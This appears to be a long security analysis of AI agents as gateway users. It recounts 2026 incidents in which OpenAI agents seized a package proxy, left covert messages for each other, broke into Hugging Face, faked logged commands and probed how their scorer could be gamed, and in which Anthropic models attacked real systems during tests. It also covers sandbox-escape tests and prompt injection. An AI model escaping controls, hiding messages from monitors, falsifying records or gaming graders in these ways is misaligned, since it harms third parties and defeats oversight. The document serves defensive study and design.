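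Isolated machines often get their software through a package proxy. Like a jump server, a package proxy connects to both the protected network and the outside world, but this one lacked two of the properties that make a jump server safe. It ran a lot of software, including a plugin system, support for several package formats and an old login service. Many of the agents also logged in with the same credential, so the proxy couldn't distinguish between them.

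### Messages on the proxy

The trouble started with tasks that agents couldn't do. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make the proxy fetch them, and accidentally left a file on the proxy. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the proxy as well as download from it, so they didn't have to break anything to do this.

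On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet, partly by using tips from this message board. Others got out the same day through WebCache, the only other permitted route. They used login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly, and set up a relay there. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about this time, but agents were still sending outside requests through the proxy in June.

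On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the proxy and later installed plugins that let them run commands on it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning other machines. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the proxy to leave messages for each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

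That decision looks worse than any of the technical flaws, because the alarm had worked and the diagnosis was right. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded the proxy and took it down late on 4 July.

On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the proxy, took it offline and revoked their credentials. A rebuilt proxy was running early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

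The agents found another flaw in the rebuilt proxy and were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the proxy came up. (JFrog's release notes later listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026).) That afternoon the agents started a new message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI could hardly have removed those permissions without making the proxy useless.

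On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went out through the proxy, which those controls had to allow.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They first took over an outside machine to work from, a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. On 10 July, they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

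On 11 July, the agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their credentials. They ran their first command there at 16:07 UTC. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying server. They also obtained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

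They also stole a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which its staff use to reach internal systems, and used it to connect the sandbox on Modal. The VPN accepted the connection because the key was valid, and this got them past the network protections around the company's code.

Hugging Face published the first version of its own account before it knew who the attacker was, which makes it a useful check on OpenAI's report. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a malicious dataset, stolen cloud and cluster credentials, and movement through several internal clusters over a weekend, all of which matches what OpenAI reported. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind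 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, to which OpenAI contributed. The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute, according to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site.

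OpenAI and Hugging Face disagree about some of the times. OpenAI's table puts the first code execution on the Modal sandbox at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face recovered a command with full administrator rights there from 04:01. OpenAI's table therefore probably misses the first execution, and its record of what its agents did may have other gaps.

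Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own models until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that its investigators had found. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But the alert that started its investigation was about something agents were doing to OpenAI itself, not the attack on Hugging Face.

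### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

During the July break-in, agents had also attacked the proxy from the inside. On 9 July, they replaced its stored copy of a trusted software image with one of their own, so any machine that requested the original could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July, they stole the key that the proxy used to sign administrator logins and left it in a part of the proxy's storage that anyone on the network could read.

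Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key and made themselves administrators. The same day, Sunday 19 July, agents broke out of the proxy's container onto the machine underneath. OpenAI's table of events shows how quickly things moved once the alarm had gone off:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity by the proxy's accounts |
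| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access tokens and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the proxy |
| 16:35 | Agents use stolen cluster credentials to start a privileged program of their own |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. Agents also gained administrator access to the cluster and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Much of the damage happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests.

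OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents could have reached any model weights. It says the incident had no impact on customer data, product functionality or availability, a list that leaves out the weights. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of the internal research models involved, and that it later moved the saved checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

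None of this is evidence of theft, and all of it would be sensible as a precaution. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox doesn't necessarily get near the weights either, because the sandbox usually holds only the computer the agent operates, while the model runs on other servers. But copies of the checkpoints had been kept outside restricted storage, the kind of scattering RAND warned about in 2024, and OpenAI hasn't said what the 956 secrets could give access to.

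A cap on outgoing data would have helped to protect weights here. On 12 July, agents brought a 731 MB private file back into OpenAI's environment through the proxy. Proxies routinely carry large downloads, so a file of that size might not stand out. But a package proxy needs to send out little more than short requests, so a strict hardware limit on outgoing data would barely have disrupted OpenAI's work. The limit wouldn't have done much to protect Hugging Face, since commands are short enough to fit within it.

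### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames the attack on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents. During training it had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which taught it to do this more often.

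OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its products would have made the incident much less likely. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is reassuring about the products but matters less for a company's core systems, because models on research clusters run without those safeguards.

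METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the internal prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

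OpenAI and Hugging Face say that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many had already worked out how to generate their flags but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

For that reason, many agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases it found were small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log after the system wrote it. Faked commands would still mislead an investigator who read an unaltered log.

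METR's review has important limits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version. The review did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's fixes. Most of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR admits it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

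### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It cut its research sandboxes off from the proxy and later removed the proxy from that environment. It also required every job there to run in a small virtual machine, which is harder to escape than a container. At first, OpenAI also denied all outgoing connections.

The longer-term design puts high-risk jobs behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Jobs and compromised services should not be able to change their own network boundaries. An agent that takes over its virtual machine, as one did on 9 July, would still be restricted by the cluster's controls.

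Removing the proxy probably matters more than adding a layer. OpenAI's network controls held on 9 July, but the agent got out through the proxy, which was the exception to them. A second layer with the same exception would have let it through too. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since its plan also calls for isolating, restricting or replacing any service that agents can still reach.

High-risk jobs may still use a cached internet service for specific purposes. This is safe only if an agent's request can never cause the service to contact the outside world. Agents had already got out through WebCache in May. It would be safer for staff to load a fixed collection of packages from outside, perhaps over a one-way link, though researchers would have to wait for anything that wasn't in it.

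OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it, so the new duty to pause addresses that failure better than an earlier warning would.

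### Anthropic's missing gateway

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs. In September, it added a fourth that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

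All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
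|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, which 15 real systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
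| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The earliest incident was in January, but nobody at Anthropic noticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either. OpenAI's agents had to scan machines, take over accounts and overload a server, and some of this set off alarms. At Anthropic, a model could simply connect, so there was no break-in at the boundary to detect. A missing gateway is much easier to fix than a flawed one, but somebody has to check whether it is there first.

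Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it admitted that it had relied too much on these statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

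That conclusion rests on Anthropic's own analysis so far. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### What Anthropic changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

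The new rules for outside testers, which Anthropic also follows, are closer to how a jump server works. By default, a sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is possible, and tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't.

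Monitoring the models' reasoning was less reliable. When Anthropic ran a new reasoning monitor on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's new monitors also examine actions, but they could be misled in a similar way. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did reliably catch the behaviour in its tests.

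Anthropic began tightening its network security in April, before it knew about any of the incidents. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort overlooked its tests, especially those that other companies ran.

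## Which jump-server assumptions fail when the user is a model

When an AI company lets its models work through a jump server, the server has users its designers did not anticipate. Some of the designers' assumptions about users still hold with small changes, but others fail, including the most basic one, that the user comes from outside the protected system.

### Traffic that starts inside

An agent's model and its tools are usually on different machines, and a program called a harness connects them:

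1. The harness sends the model a task and a list of the tools it can use.
2. The model, running on a server that holds the weights, replies with text that contains a command.
3. The harness runs the command in the agent's workspace, typically a sandbox.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

This loop may repeat thousands of times. A jump server checks people on their way into the protected zone, but here the decisions come from inside the zone and take effect outside it.

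The usual firewall rule does not block attacks sent in a model's replies. Under Australia's manual, a protected server may answer connections but not open them. This arrangement complies because the harness opens every connection and the model only replies. A firewall that filters by source and destination will pass a reply whether it contains an attack or a spreadsheet formula.

The company therefore has to put its checks at the exit, on the commands the harness will run and the systems the workspace can reach. A bandwidth cap can't replace these checks, because commands take up so little data. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote 500 tokens for each of their roughly 17,600 actions, their commands came to about 35 MB. A 5 kb/s link could carry that in less than 16 hours, and the attack lasted days.

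### A user made from the asset

Jump servers assume that the user is separate from the protected asset. An administrator's commands to a database, for example, don't contain the data stored in it, so a company can treat them as less sensitive than the database's replies. This assumption fails when the user is a model and the asset is its weights, because the weights produce everything the model writes. A rival can learn from any of that output, as it does in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs.

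A model can't recite its own weights, though, just as people can't list the strengths of the connections in their own brains. To copy itself, it would have to run a command on a machine that can read the weights file. The distinction between user and asset still mostly holds for an agent that builds web pages in a separate sandbox. It fails when the agent's job is to speed up the serving software or repair a stalled training run, because those jobs involve the machines that hold the weights.

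A model is also harder to lock out than a human administrator. A company can suspend an administrator and leave the database running, but suspending a model may mean shutting down a product. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. Only a few employees had been using that model. Suspending a model with millions of customers would be a much harder decision, and the company might put it off.

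### Many copies with the same habits

A company may take months to hire and vet an administrator, but it can start a thousand copies of a model in minutes if it has the chips. The copies also have the same weaknesses, which undermines any control that relies on users being independent.

The clearest case is two-party authorization, which assumes that the approvers fail independently. If an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each of two independent approvers, the chance of corrupting both is 1 in 10,000. If the approvers are two copies of one model, an input that fools the first will probably fool the second, so the chance stays close to 1%. Using models from different developers helps, but they may have learned from much of the same text and so may be fooled by some of the same inputs.

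Copies of a model can also share what they find with each other. When OpenAI cleaned up its package proxy on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Training may also spread discoveries. The agents that started the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, so the model may have learned to use message boards then, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

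Models don't always cooperate like this. Each incident at Anthropic involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. OpenAI had trained its prototype to work with other agents, and they could leave messages on the shared proxy. A company can't assume that its models lack such training or a shared place to leave messages, but it can at least control whether they have such a place.

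### Users who can break the gateway, or rewrite it

Digital could keep its gateway safe by having a few experts maintain it better than most intruders could attack it. That advantage shrinks when the ordinary users are expert at finding flaws. OpenAI's agents found several flaws in the proxy that its maker hadn't known about.

According to OpenAI, agents also used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of the proxy's container on 19 July. They noticed that the machine ran an affected version, fetched a working attack and adapted it. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives companies seven days to install critical updates, which is a long time if an agent on the network can read about a flaw and start using it the same day.

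A more skilled model isn't necessarily more likely to attack. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor and less inclined to leave its sandbox. But the gateway still has to withstand what its users can do if they misbehave. Defenders can use the same skill. OpenAI has had its own models search its critical infrastructure for flaws, which should help most where the gateway is small enough for defenders to fix every flaw the models find.

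Models also now write much of the code at AI companies. Designers of jump servers could assume that users weren't writing the server's software, but an agent may now draft the firewall rules, the service that issues certificates, or the harness that limits other agents. Every later copy of the model could find a flaw that the agent introduced, deliberately or by accident.

The normal defence is to have somebody review each change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among its "blocking interventions", alongside weight security and sandboxing. But if agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the company needs more than 30 full-time human reviewers. Most companies will let models do some of the reviewing, even though an attacker can write code to fool them. It makes more sense to reserve human reviewers for the gateway's own code, and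 to keep that code short.

### Logins and sanctions

A log entry about a person identifies someone an investigator can interview. It is less clear what the entry should identify when the user is a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model, one of them with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A log that recorded only which weights were running wouldn't show which safeguards were on. The log also needs to record the safeguards, the copy of the model, its instructions, its task, and the person who started the job.

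Sanctions carry over to models even less well. An administrator who copies the weights may lose a career or go to prison, and that threat deters many people who would never be caught. A company can retrain a model that misbehaves, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing an employee, and deleting one copy does not deter the others.

Insider-threat programmes also look for human warning signs. The NIST guidance that Thiergart's draft builds on recommends using personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and persistent disgruntlement often precede some insider crimes. A model has no personnel file, but it leaves a transcript of its commands and, often, its written reasoning, which is far more than an employer has on any employee. The company can't assume that the transcript is truthful, given the faked steps that METR found.

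### The confused deputy

A trusted user can also do harm on someone else's behalf without meaning to. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics and the company kept its billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

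Every part had followed its rules. Hardy explains that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, since other files in the directory were sensitive too. The engineers tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

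An AI agent is an even easier deputy to confuse than the compiler, which treated the file name only as a file name. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can put instructions in the data, an attack called prompt injection. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says the injected instructions make the model obey the attacker and ignore its original guidelines, and reports that some deployed agents have used prompt injection on other agents.

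Suppose a researcher asks an agent to read 500 customer bug reports and fix the easy ones. One report contains an instruction to paste the server's settings into the reply. The agent is allowed to read the settings, because it needs them to fix bugs, and it is allowed to reply to customers. If it follows the instruction, a gateway that checks only credentials and permissions will let the reply through, and the log will record two permitted actions by a valid user.

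Attackers can also supply the agent's tools. In February 2026, the security firm Koi.ai examined about 10,700 add-on "skills" in ClawHub, an open marketplace for agents, and found that 824 (nearly 8%) were malicious or unauthorised, according to FDD. These skills opened backdoors to everything the agent could reach.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company would give it another for the statistics file. The compiler would have to specify which capability it was using, and a customer without one for the billing file couldn't pass one on. Hardy's company built an operating system on this principle, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He left readers to show that ordinary access lists don't solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved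 in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access-list and capability systems are fundamentally different.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, recommends the same remedy for AI agents. An agent would get capabilities only for the files one task needs. This limits the damage well, but it doesn't fully solve the bug-report problem, because the agent handling the reports needs both the settings and the ability to reply. A company could split the job between two agents. One would read the reports and pass on only a category and a line number, and the other would fix the code without reading a customer's words. The second agent would miss any useful detail that the category and line number left out.

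A gateway can also be a confused deputy. OpenAI's package proxy used its own authority to make internet requests for agents that had no authority to make them, much as the compiler at Tymshare used its authority on behalf of a user who lacked it.

### Is a model just another insider?

Many people in the industry would say that none of this needs a new theory, since companies have always had to protect themselves from powerful employees. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made this argument in October 2026. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), he wants companies to treat all frontier models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can, even without malice, make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control.

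*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) proposes that companies manage models much as they manage staff, by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. The controls would sit outside the model. The essay traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program should be unable to bypass or alter the controls on what it may do. It also warns against having one opaque model monitor another inside an opaque harness, which it calls "nested black boxes".

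*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares an agent to a brilliant bank analyst, who doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account just for being brilliant. Government guidance is moving the same way. The 2026 revision of the insider-threat guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the first in six years and covers AI manipulation and machine identities, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

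Thiergart's draft also calls misaligned or compromised models a "distinct form of insider threat" and says that the defences against them "substantially overlap" with those against states. The overlap holds for controls that don't depend on the insider's character. A hardware cap on outgoing data slows a bribed engineer and a hijacked agent equally. Signed code, isolated enclaves and short-lived certificates also work against both.

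A model is easier to manage than a human insider in one respect. A company can test a model with 1,700 staged temptations to misbehave before putting it to work, which an employer can't do with a job applicant.

The comparison fails for controls that rely on insiders being few, independent or afraid of punishment. Thiergart's draft includes one such control, dual approval. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but this achieves nothing if they are all copies of one model. The draft says that it doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned AI and that later versions probably will. The task force therefore hasn't yet covered what the phrase "substantially overlap" leaves out.

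The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also seem to think ordinary insider controls are not enough. They ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among all AI security priorities, and threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth in cost-effectiveness. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents, but the experts did the ranking.

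### What the weakened-sandbox tests measured

A company's spending on these measures should depend partly on how often models try to escape. Anthropic has tested this in sandboxes it deliberately weakened.

In a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic counted how often a model used material from outside its sandbox, such as files or credentials. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The rates for two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, were 3.3% and 5.1%.

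*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second, fuller test, Siren, which gives models routine tasks with something useful just outside the boundary. Faisal reports that the test has 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, many with a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The models never had permission to leave the faulty sandboxes. They ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products, inside a second, hardened sandbox that protected real systems.

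The newest models still reached outside in 21 to 32% of Siren's scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 therefore measures how often it used outside material in one test, and is a poor guide to how often it goes looking. Looking also matters for a weight enclave, because an agent that lists the files on a forbidden server has already shown that the boundary is open, and others may learn from its transcript where the gap is.

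None of these figures is a rate of escape in ordinary work. Every sandbox had a hole and every scenario had bait, so the tests measure how often a model takes an opening that exists. Even 3.1% adds up when there are many agents. If ten of them independently meet such an opening, the chance that at least one uses what's outside is

1 − 0.969^10 ≈ 27%

With 100 agents, it is about 96%. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is a big improvement in the model's behaviour, but a company with thousands of agents still needs a boundary that agents cannot bypass.

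The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a separate audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model scoring evidence from Mythos 5.2's internal workings concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

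In Siren, models became 68 to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt named the type of sandbox and set out six rules, including one to stop and say so when a task needed something missing. Deadlines and cost warnings had much less effect than prompts that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing the wording about authority and thorough searching cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models.

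Siren can't confirm Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any barrier, because every barrier in it was faulty by design. Anthropic says the measures don't replace a properly configured and patched sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also hasn't fully established why the newer models do better. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection will be trying to override its rules.

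### Designing for users that are models

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) argues that restricting agents' tools and permissions is a promising way to keep control of them in high-stakes work. For a company with weights to protect, six restrictions follow fairly directly from how a model differs from an administrator, though each has a drawback.

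Agents' workspaces should be outside the weight enclave, as Thiergart's draft requires for experiments that models run. Then, even if an agent takes over its workspace, there is still a boundary between it and the weights. This arrangement prevents agents from working directly on the serving software or the model's internals. Like the interpretability researcher, an agent has to submit signed jobs and wait for the results, and everything it writes uses some of the capacity of the enclave's capped link.

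Each copy of a model needs its own credential, which should expire quickly and work only from that copy's workspace. According to Neely, Nadella told an audience in Sydney that every agent should have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Responders can then cut off one agent without stopping every job, and a credential posted on a message board is useless to other agents because it doesn't work from their workspaces. If 1,200 agents renew their credentials every hour, the company has to issue 28,800 a day. A server can do that easily, but it is another machine that stops all work if it fails and lets an intruder impersonate any agent if it is captured. Separate credentials also don't stop agents from talking to each other.

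Requests to the gateway should be narrow and typed, with each field accepting only one kind of value. An agent that needs software would send a package name from an approved list and a version number, and couldn't include a web address or free text. This removes most of the ways to turn the gateway into a confused deputy. The agent could still leak information through its choices, because choosing one package from a list of 10,000 conveys about 13 bits. Twenty such choices can convey a 256-bit key to anyone who can see the requests, so the gateway shouldn't forward them outside.

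Engineers have to define every type of request, and an agent that needs anything else gets stuck. The trouble at OpenAI started with stuck agents, so agents need a legitimate way to ask for help, and someone has to respond. In Siren, giving models a tool for reporting problems with the sandbox reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points.

Agents should have no write access to the gateway's storage, settings or code, because anything an agent can change there, even a folder name, may become a message to the next agent. They would read only packages that staff had loaded in advance. Agents with a good reason to share work would need a separate place to do it, where the company can read everything. Engineers would also have to write urgent fixes to the gateway's code themselves, although a model could still point out the flaw.

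Two people should approve any operation that copies, moves or exports weights, or changes who can reach them. A model can prepare the request but shouldn't count as one of the two approvers. The approval screen should show details of the operation itself, such as the destination and the number of bytes, because an agent's summary could be mistaken or part of an attack. This is practical only if such requests are rare. At five minutes each, ten requests a day would take each approver less than an hour, but a thousand would take more than 80 hours, and approvers would soon approve them without reading. The company also needs approvers on duty at night, or has to let jobs wait until morning.

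The last restriction is Nadella's emergency brake, which lets an authorised person halt a model in the middle of a task. It has to work even if agents control the gateway, where an intruder can block any stop command sent through it. A separate control network or a switch on the power supply avoids this. A model is easier to stop than a human intruder in one way, because it can't issue any more commands once the servers that run it are off.

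Programs that the agents have already started will keep running after the agents are stopped. OpenAI says agents left a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. The company therefore has to shut down the workspaces too, and it needs contacts at other organisations in case something has already got out.

False alarms are expensive. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every hour of downtime wastes $20,000, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. An attacker who can trigger the stop can use it for sabotage, so access to it must be restricted, but without requiring so many approvals that nobody can use it in time. The people on call need clear authority to use it and a clear rule about when they must, since OpenAI's responders let the agents carry on in June.

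## Testing the gateway and rating the result

A single attempt to load a web page from inside Irregular's test environments would have shown that they had internet access, months before Anthropic found out. Anyone judging whether a weight enclave is isolated should therefore ask for evidence that someone has tried to get data out of it, as well as the network diagram.

Control SC-7(10) in SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at intervals it sets itself. Thiergart's draft standard for SL5 is an overlay on this catalogue, so it lists only what an AI company has to add or change.

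### Six checks

The checks below go in order, because a tester can only try the routes she knows about.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Map every route out | Every path to the outside goes through an approved gateway | An unlisted path, or a service that nobody admits to running |
| Send data out from inside | Nothing arrives outside, and every attempt raises an alert | Data arrives, or a blocked attempt leaves no record |
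| Overload the rate limit | The total received outside stays under the cap throughout | The total rises when the tester adds connections or restarts a device |
| Destroy the gateway | The central store has every action up to the end, and an alarm goes off when records stop | Entries are missing or altered, or nobody notices the silence |
| Time a drill | Staff stop everything before an intruder could take more than the company can afford to lose | The alarm works but nobody acts on it in time |
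| Repeat after each change | The latest results are for the configuration now running | The configuration is newer than the results |

The tester maps the routes by listing every service that a machine in the enclave can contact, then everything those services can contact, until she finds nothing new. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so a map that stopped after one step would have shown them as closed and missed the way out through the package proxy. She should also trace connections through other shared services, such as name lookup, backups and monitoring, and compare the map with a month of recorded traffic in case the documents she worked from are wrong.

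Some routes run through other companies. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the report of that name, says the contractors didn't reach any weights. But they came in through the vendors' systems, which a map of Anthropic's own network could easily leave out.

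For the exfiltration test, the tester puts a 20 GB file of random data in the enclave, the size of a 2 TB model compressed by a factor of 100. She tries to send it to a server she controls outside, first directly, then hidden in name lookups, through the proxy, and in small pieces inside ordinary-looking answers. She does this with an ordinary user's permissions and again with an administrator's, since an intruder may have both. Before starting, she has to check that her server can receive data from an open network, because a mistyped address would make every attempt fail even if the enclave leaks.

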